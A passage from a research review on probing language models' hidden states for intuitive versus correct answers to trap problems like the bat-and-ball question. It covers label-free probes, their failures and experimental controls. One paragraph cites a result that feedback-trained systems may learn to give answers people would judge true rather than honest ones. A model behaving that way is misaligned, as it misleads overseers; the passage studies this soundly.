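One solution is to fix the probe's sign on ordinary questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and keep it when scoring the trap questions. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If a probe puts two claims on opposite sides, the statement that both are true must be false, so the side it falls on is the "false" side. For example, "The ball costs 10 cents and the ball costs 5 cents" can't be true. If "The ball costs 5 cents" falls on the same side as that statement, the probe is tracking the intuitive answer. Burns and colleagues present this method as possible in principle, and it would work only if the model judges the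 combined statements correctly.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues were the first to show in controlled experiments that label-free methods can follow a feature other than truth. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The basic task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

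In one experiment, "Banana" was added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free methods fell to about 50% accuracy on the reviews, the same as guessing. The principal-component method and a clustering method mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results varied with its starting point, and many runs separated the prompts perfectly by the added word.

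This is surprising because both versions of a prompt contain the same added word, so its effect should cancel out. The word can still affect the probe only if the hidden state encodes a combination of the word and the label, such as a feature that is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed". If models encode such arbitrary combinations, a probe could also pick up whether a claim names the smaller price.

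A more realistic experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and stated whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, which was random, instead of the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similar effect only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The supervised probes still predicted the sentiment well, so the states contained that information.

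Alice's stated opinion and the proposed answer are drawn from the same set of words. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may therefore have succeeded by detecting whether the two words match, rather than by reading Alice's beliefs.

Their third experiment avoids this by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. Worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, when she gave the wrong topic because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The other label-free methods remained accurate on both.

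The probes did well on most questions but made systematic errors on one kind, which is the pattern one would worry about on trap problems. The researchers could see this because they chose the probes' sign using only the texts that weren't about companies. If they had chosen whichever sign did better on the company texts, the probes that gave Alice's answer would have looked correct.

However, the prompts ended with a sentence like "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice would choose the wrong topic, that sentence is true when it names the wrong topic. The CCS probes that matched Alice's answer may therefore have classified the sentence correctly. If so, the experiment shows that the question was ambiguous more than that the probes failed to find truth.

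Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods, because representing what different people believe helps a model predict text. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so more consistency requirements may not exclude them. By the same reasoning, a model might represent "the answer most people give", which for the bat-and-ball problem is 10 cents. Nobody has shown that models do this for trap problems.

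### Maths problems with a professor's opinion

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. For the experiments on salient features, they used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't trained to follow instructions, with no chain of thought. Besides CCS and the principal-component method, they tried prompts that used the model's own earlier labels as examples. They also trained a probe with correct labels on easy number comparisons, hoping it would carry over to harder questions.

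They gave the model school maths problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The claim to judge was that Response 1 was more correct than Response 2. They then added one of three features to the prompt, each of which favoured or altered one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Added feature | What changed | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A professor is said to have reached the same answer as one solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
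| Punctuation | One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

These figures describe most, but not all, of the methods. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement did the most damage because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

Another explanation is that a professor's answer is normally good evidence. The researchers assigned it at random, but the prompt did not reveal this. Unlike exclamation marks, the professor's answer could reasonably shift a model's uncertain estimate of which solution was correct, and the probes may have detected that shifted estimate. The same ambiguity would arise if a prompt mentioned that most people answer 10 cents.

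The task also differs from answering a trap problem immediately. The model wrote no reasoning of its own, but the two solutions it compared contained worked steps. A probe could succeed by detecting a faulty step, whereas a bare claim such as "The ball costs 10 cents" contains no steps.

### Political leaning and factual accuracy

To test a more natural conflict, Canavan and colleagues used political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, all the methods tracked leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, nearly all of them still matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The only exceptions were ensembles of principal components, which combine the scores of many components instead of relying on the top one.

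Even the probe trained on number comparisons followed political leaning, so training on correct labels for easy questions didn't fix the problem. A separate test on news comments gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except the one that reused the model's own labels matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

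Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that label-free probes mostly follow whichever feature is most salient. They inferred salience from which feature the probes followed, rather than measuring it separately, so it can't also explain why the probes followed that feature. A fairer test would be to use supervised probes to measure how much the hidden states vary with each feature, and then predict which one the label-free probes will follow before fitting any of them.

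The model's knowledge could matter as much as salience. A statement's leaning is often clear from its subject and wording, but judging whether it is correct may take facts that a small model lacks. If the model's internal state contains little information about factual correctness, a label-free probe can't recover much of it.

A diagram in the paper lists "human beliefs" first among the features that may be more salient than truth. None of the experiments tests the kind of common human error found in trap problems, since the professor's answers were random and political leaning is not a mistake. The results make it plausible, but don't show, that a label-free probe would follow an intuitive wrong answer.

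### Attempts to make the probes more reliable

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that subtracting the averages removes only the most salient difference, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and that the next most salient difference may not be truth. Its method sorts the hidden states into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from the states in it. In principle, this would remove the effect of a feature such as the professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths problems with the professor and found no appreciable improvement.

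Ensembles did better on the political statements, but they didn't succeed reliably on the other tests. Canavan and colleagues combined either random probes or the leading principal components, using 128 or 256 at a time. One version went through them in turn and reversed any that disagreed on most examples with the ensemble built up to that point. Another gave more weight to those that did well on the easy number comparisons. One possible explanation for the ensembles' success on the political statements is that political leaning dominated the top component, while several weaker components carried some information about factual correctness that added up when they were combined.

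Trap problems would be harder for both versions. In the set of 200 claims, an intuition probe and a truth probe agree on 180, so neither would be reversed for disagreeing with the majority. Both probes would do well on easy questions, where the quick answer is right. An ensemble would still need examples where the intuitive and correct answers differ, and a reason to prefer the correct one.

Canavan and colleagues also report that CCS and the principal-component method did at least as well when trained only on incorrect maths solutions as when trained on balanced sets, but significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions. The balance of a training set can therefore change the result in ways that are hard to predict. This matters for tests with trap problems, because a training set of only intuitive answers would contain only false claims.

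The other result comes from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given a mix of maths solutions and political opinions, which have no correct answer. All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods scored the opinions about as confidently as the maths. A confident score for "The ball costs 5 cents" is therefore weak evidence that the model has settled on an answer.

### Labels that predict one another

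*Internal coherence maximization* looks for a set of labels that fit together, without using hidden states. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Given many unlabelled claims, the algorithm scores each possible labelling:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The model supplies the probabilities, given the other labelled claims as examples. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one label at a time. It also resolves contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true. It usually keeps a change only if it raises the score.

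The contradiction rule has the same weakness as CCS on trap problems. It forbids marking both 5 and 10 cents as true, but allows either to be marked true alone. The choice depends on which labels the model can predict more easily.

These results are the strongest support for label-free methods. On GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues checked repeatedly for leaked labels, and one of them reproduced the results with separate code. The method failed when they defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because the model's concept of a good poem includes no such rule.

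The TruthfulQA result is the closest evidence on intuitive errors, since many people believe the false answers in that dataset. It shows that a label-free method can recover the correct answer even when a popular wrong one exists. The method succeeded with a 70-billion-parameter model, but the 8-billion-parameter version did moderately worse than the one trained on correct labels. TruthfulQA also tests misconceptions about facts, which a large model may have seen corrected many times in its training text, whereas a new bat-and-ball problem requires a calculation.

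Probes that read hidden states did worse on the same questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes on Chinchilla had poor accuracy on TruthfulQA with a plain prompt. Accuracy improved, especially for the principal-component and clustering methods, when the prompt told the model to read each question literally and avoid common myths. This fits the idea that a prompt's wording can make the correct answer more salient, but a researcher has to know that myths are a risk to write such a prompt. The gain was also less systematic in the other two models.

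Critics object that a search for coherence may settle on labels that are consistent with each other but false. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the model's training already makes most such labels unlikely, because they contradict what the model has learned. This defence is reasonable for well-known facts but weaker for a model that immediately answers 10 cents, since it may also predict the label "true" more readily for that answer.

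The same algorithm can also recover views that have nothing to do with truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes using it to infer how different groups would answer survey questions. It did poorly for some groups, but accuracy rose by up to 33% when people labeled the four questions with the least certain answers. A few labels might also help on trap problems, but labeling only the least certain claims could miss the traps if the model is confident in a wrong answer such as 10 cents.

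Correct labels for everything people can check also wouldn't guarantee honest answers to questions they can't check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always right. The system may instead learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true. The theorem doesn't cover label-free probes, but they can fail in a similar way, because a person who falls for the trap in the bat-and-ball problem would judge "10 cents" to be true.

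### When would the correct answer be more salient?

No study has measured the salience of both answers on trap problems, so the conditions that favour each must be inferred from the other evidence.

The correct answer should be more salient in a model that already gives it immediately, particularly in late layers. Hu and colleagues found that a model can favor a tempting answer in earlier layers even when it ends up giving the correct one, so a probe might recover different answers from different layers of the same model. The correct answer should also be more salient when the claims are easy to check. The model can check the total in "The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05" with one addition, but for "The ball costs 5 cents" it must first work out the price of the bat.

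Memorisation would also make 5 cents stand out in the famous problem, and perhaps in its matched control too, where it is wrong.

The intuitive answer should be more salient if the model tends to give it immediately, or if the correct answer takes more steps than the model can complete in a single pass. Adding more trap problems to the training set wouldn't necessarily change this. In the invented example, the probe follows the stronger feature on trap problems whatever their share of the set, as long as ordinary claims determine the probe's sign. A larger share would only make the failure easier to see in the overall accuracy.

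If these inferences are right, a label-free probe will usually agree with the model's immediate answer on trap problems, and will add the least information where that answer is wrong. The exceptions would be models that represent the correct answer strongly and then override it. GPT-J nearly did this when its late layers copied wrong labels. A label-free probe on the middle layers of such a model might recover an answer that the model doesn't give.

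## Controls that separate an encoded answer from wording, memory and difficulty

A label-free probe can recover an answer only if the hidden state contains it. The main experiments so far have looked for such answers in quite different ways.

| Study | Problems | Models | State read | Target of the reading | Matched controls | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Capitals, animals, gender sentences, syllogisms | 18 base models | Last prompt token, every layer | Correct answer against intuitive answer, by lens | In part | None |
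| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Syllogisms | Ten Qwen and Gemma models | Last token before the verdict | The model's verdicts on validity and plausibility | Yes | Steering |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Car wash and similar errands | Seven open-weight models | None, only output scores | Preference for "walk" over "drive" | A coffee-shop trip | None inside the model |
| Li, Krishnan and Padman | Unstated requirements | Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B | Last prompt token | Whether the requirement applies | Loosely matched pairs | Patching |
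| Cox and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | Five instruction-tuned models | Last prompt token, before reasoning | The model's final answer | No | Steering |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Tool use | Reasoning-trained models | Just before the first reasoning token | Whether the model will call a tool | No | Steering |
| Canavan and colleagues | Maths with a professor's opinion | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | After a claim comparing two solutions | Correctness, without labels | Opinion set at random | None |

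The experiments agree that a model's state can carry information relevant to the answer before the model writes anything, and that a misleading feature, such as a famous city or a believable conclusion, can affect the answer or the reading of that state.

The studies also measure different things. Only Hu and colleagues compared the intuitive and correct answers inside the model, and they did not intervene on it. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted what the model would eventually do, whether right or wrong. Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for a fact about the errand rather than the answer "drive".

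Cox and colleagues think their probes detect concepts such as plausibility, which then determine the answer, rather than the answer itself. When they applied the logit lens to the probe directions, the top words tended to be general, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, instead of the answer labels. A similar probe on the bat-and-ball problem might detect that the question looks like a trick. The probe could then predict a final answer of 5 cents even if the model's state did not encode that answer.

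### Wording

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deduction, generalisation from examples and the search for the best explanation. They used 250 questions for each kind of reasoning and took each kind from a different benchmark. The probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy from activations at the last prompt token in layer 32 of 40.

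The researchers then predicted each hidden state from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the reply length. They subtracted that prediction and retrained the probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%.

This fall is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the kind of reasoning, because a linear probe would have failed even if it did. Each benchmark supplied only one kind of reasoning, so the source and the label were the same variable, and subtracting everything that goes with the source makes the average state the same for all three kinds. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove real signal, and they left a milder version, without the source, for later work. The study does show that the original 100% was no evidence about reasoning, because a probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%.

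Their steering test is also inconclusive. Steering towards another kind of reasoning corrected 40.0% of the errors tested, compared with 31.7% for random directions. The reported p-value implies that 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. But the test covered at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Probes can also pick up surface features of the questions when these all come from a single benchmark. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes for five ethical frameworks and later found that the probes depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on common-sense morality was close to chance on questions about justice but still made confident predictions, so high confidence doesn't show that a probe detects the intended property.

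A study that took trap problems from one collection and ordinary problems from another would have the same flaw as the reasoning benchmarks. Matched controls help only if the match is close, and just 4 of 100 audited pairs in the earlier car-wash benchmark met the later standard. Even in the bat-and-ball pair, only the trap contains the words "more than the ball", so a probe could tell the two problems apart by that phrase alone.

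One remedy is to put the phrase in both versions:

- **Trap:** A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents.
- **Control:** A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1, which is more than the ball. The ball costs 10 cents.

The control still has an extra comma and two extra words, so a researcher would need several rewordings, some to train the probe and others to test it.

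Li, Zhang and colleagues also controlled for the effect of adding a clause. They stated in one version of a CORE-100 problem that a couch was far too heavy to carry, and mentioned its light gray fabric cover in another. For the bat-and-ball problem, one could add "so the bat does not cost exactly $1" to one version and "and the bat has a plain wooden handle" to another. If both clauses changed the probe's reading equally, the reading would not depend on the added information about the price.

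### Difficulty

A probe for correctness can succeed by recognising hard questions, as Kirin's second set of puzzles (1,164) shows. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning from a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token.

The hidden states raised the AUC by 0.153 over token confidence alone. Kirin then added facts about the question to the baseline, including prompt length and the number of proof steps. This baseline reached 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states' 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The hidden states therefore added little or perhaps nothing to the baseline across questions.

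In 73 pairs of attempts at the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain. But a simple classifier using only the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Both may have detected attempts that would reach a wrong answer quickly. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt would answer first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, it was right in 53% of pairs, close to chance.

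This comparison can't be used on the pre-reasoning state, because two attempts at the same prompt share the same state at the last prompt token and differ only once the model starts to write. Before that point, a researcher can separate the answer from difficulty by testing which price the state encodes more strongly, since the difficulty of a bat-and-ball problem doesn't reveal whether the correct price is 20 or 30 cents. Difficulty can reveal whether the model is likely to give the intuitive answer, so a probe trained to predict "intuitive or correct" could still be detecting difficulty instead of an encoded answer.

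*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that a probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Half of the 1,500 competition-style problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Those figures imply that a classifier given only the easy or hard label would reach an AUC of about 0.77. David's baselines used the length of the reasoning and the model's uncertainty about the next token, but not this label. The probe did capture some information beyond the label, because its AUC was 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones.

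The probe's performance fell later in the reasoning. David attributes this to selection, because easy problems finish early and leave mostly hard ones behind. The sample shrank from 1,500 after four tokens to 566 after 512. A study of when 5 cents becomes readable during a chain of thought would have to follow the same bat-and-ball problems throughout, because otherwise a change in the average could just reflect which problems remain.

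David let the models write at most 512 tokens, so the 566 remaining solutions may have been unfinished. If unfinished solutions counted as wrong, the probe was partly predicting length. Kirin found that the token limit had a large effect on measured accuracy on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct.

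### Memory

Changing the numbers in the problem rules out recall of the original price, but only changing its structure can distinguish solving the problem from applying the remembered rule "subtract, then halve". This table shows four versions of the problem, with all answers in cents.

| Version | Quick answer | Correct answer | Remembered answer | Remembered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 together, bat costs $1 more than the ball | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
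| $1.90 together, bat costs $1.30 more than the ball | 60 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| $1.90 together, bat costs $1.30 | 60 | 60 | 5 | 30 |
| A bat and three balls cost $1.90, bat costs $1.30 more than one ball | 20 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

In the last row, the quick method takes $1.30 as the price of the bat and divides the remaining 60 cents among three balls, giving 20 cents each. But the bat costs $1.30 plus the price of a ball, so the 60 cents must cover four ball prices, or 15 cents each. All four candidate answers are different. Changing the number of balls also means the correct answer is no longer always half the quick one. A researcher would still have to check that models give 20 cents when they answer this version immediately.

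*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) uses templates to generate 200 variants of each cognitive reflection problem it studies. On the bat-and-ball variants, OLMo3-7B mostly kept giving the intuitive answer, while OLMo3-32B, after enough training, began to switch between the intuitive and correct answers. A probe result from one checkpoint may therefore not hold at the next. Templates usually preserve the structure of the problem, though, so they don't rule out the possibility that a model is applying a remembered rule.

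The correct answer in the third row of the table is 60 cents. If a probe still favours 30 cents there, it is probably detecting the rule. Similarly, the models that Fascendini and colleagues tested kept giving remembered solutions to altered riddles.

### Baselines without hidden states

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the strongest baselines they could find that used no hidden states. They collected 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before evaluating the probes, they decided that a probe had to beat the best baseline by at least 0.05 in AUC to count as using information from the hidden states.

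The main probe predicted whether a solution was correct with an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe was reliably better, but not by the required margin.

A weaker baseline would have changed the conclusion. A linear classifier with the same eleven features reached only 0.755 and 0.738, and the probe would have cleared the margin for both models. Still, adding the probe's score to the stronger text classifier raised its AUC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states seem to add a little.

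The researchers also tried to locate the step at which a solution became almost impossible to rescue. A probe trained specifically for this task on the smaller model came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time. A rule based only on the solution's length did so 46.9% of the time, and the probe didn't beat it in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the model's states may contain some information about the step that a single probe couldn't extract reliably.

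These probes read states from the written reasoning, so their baselines could use that text too. A baseline for the pre-reasoning state should use only the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses four such baselines, ranging from a simple word classifier to one that also uses each question's expected difficulty. Hidden states added little to predictions of correctness for Qwen3-1.7B, but they added 21 to 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B on balanced samples from two trivia sets. The paper also warns that choosing the best of 29 layers favours the probe, so a lead of one or two points may come from that choice alone.

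For bat-and-ball problems, the baseline should use the prompt's words and numbers as input. In the usual version, the intuitive and correct prices are both linear functions of the total, T, and the difference, D, so a linear baseline will predict them perfectly and the hidden states cannot improve the prediction. If the number of balls, n, varies across problems, the correct price is (T − D)/(n + 1), which a linear baseline cannot compute exactly.

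The model's pre-reasoning state depends only on the prompt, so a powerful enough baseline that reads the prompt would match any probe of that state. If the baseline can solve the problem itself, matching the probe doesn't show that the model failed to solve it. The useful comparison is with a baseline that can use wording and simple relations between numbers but can't do the full calculation.

### Keeping versions of a problem together

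A probe can also appear to succeed because of how the data are split between training and test sets. Suppose a researcher writes a bat-and-ball problem with a total of $1.90 and a difference of $1.30, a control with the same amounts, and a reworded copy of each. All four versions should go into the same set. Otherwise, the probe can learn from the training versions that this pair of amounts goes with 30 cents. It also helps to keep some prices out of training, so that the test includes correct answers the probe has never seen.

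Subhnil and colleagues compared splitting the data by problem with splitting it by individual solution. In the split by solution, 97.6% of the test solutions came from problems that also appeared in training. The overall AUC barely changed between the two splits. But in the smaller model, the estimated difference in the probe's miss rate between two kinds of failure fell from 0.085 in the split by solution to 0.037 in the split by problem. A good overall score therefore does not rule out an effect of leakage on the finer results.

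### A third answer

Most tests on trap problems compare only the intuitive answer with the correct one. A probe can therefore score the correct answer higher just because it scores the intuitive one low, even if it can't distinguish the correct answer from other wrong answers. This could happen if the model was trained on many trap problems and learned that the obvious answer is usually wrong.

Scoring a third answer separates these cases. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.90 together and the bat costs $1.30 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 60 cents, the correct answer is 30 cents, and 20 cents is neither. The invented scores below show how strongly a probe marks the claim "The ball costs this much" as true for each amount.

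| What the state contains | 60 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents | Prefers 30 to 60? | Prefers 30 to 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Only that 60 is wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | No, they tie |
| Only that lower prices are likelier | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes | No |

All three probes would score perfectly on a test that used only the prices 60 and 30. Adding the third price shows that only one of them identifies the correct answer.

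Real scores will usually fall between these cases. The probe's preference for the correct answer then splits into two parts:

correct − intuitive = (correct − third) + (third − intuitive)

Suppose the average scores are 0.15 for the intuitive answer, 0.70 for the correct one and 0.60 for the third, which is another wrong price. The correct answer scores 0.55 above the intuitive one but only 0.10 above the other wrong price. The remaining 0.45 is due to the intuitive answer's low score, so reporting only the 0.55 would greatly overstate the evidence that the state encodes the correct answer.

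The third answer should sometimes be below the correct price, at 20 cents, and sometimes above it, at 45. If it is always below, a probe that favours larger numbers will pass that half of the test. Each price should also appear equally often as the intuitive, correct and third answer across the whole set, so that a preference for round or common prices cancels out. A probe trained without labels still needs its sign fixed on ordinary questions.

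This control would be easy to add to some of the earlier experiments. For example, Hu and colleagues could compare Springfield with Peoria as well as with Chicago. If Springfield ranked above Chicago but not above Peoria, the model would have rejected the famous city without selecting the capital. The control is impossible for syllogisms, because rejecting "invalid" is the same as choosing "valid".

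### A causal test

Even a probe that passes all these checks may read information that the model doesn't use. One could test this by copying the part of the state that the probe reads from one problem into another. In the source problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.50 together and the bat costs $1.10 more than the ball, so the intuitive answer is 40 cents and the correct one is 20. In the receiving problem, they cost $1.90 together and the bat costs $1.30, so the ball costs 60 cents. Both prompts end just before the digit where these answers differ.

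If the receiving run gives 20 cents, the transferred part probably contained the final correct answer. A reply of 40 would suggest that it contained only the result of the subtraction. If the reply stays at 60, the later layers may not use the transferred part, or they may compute the price another way.

The receiving problem is a control because, in another trap problem, later layers might halve the transferred 40 and produce 20, which would look as though the correct answer had been there already. The test should also include changes of the same size in random directions, since a large enough disturbance can alter an answer whatever its direction.

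The researcher should also check whether the transfer changes more than the first few words of the reply. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushing Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state in one direction made most of its false answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals. Starting the reply with the same words, without changing the hidden state, gave the same proportion. For the bat-and-ball problem, the equivalent test is to start the reply with "20 cents" in an unchanged run and let the model explain its answer. If the explanation matches the one it gives after the transfer, the transfer may have only supplied those words.
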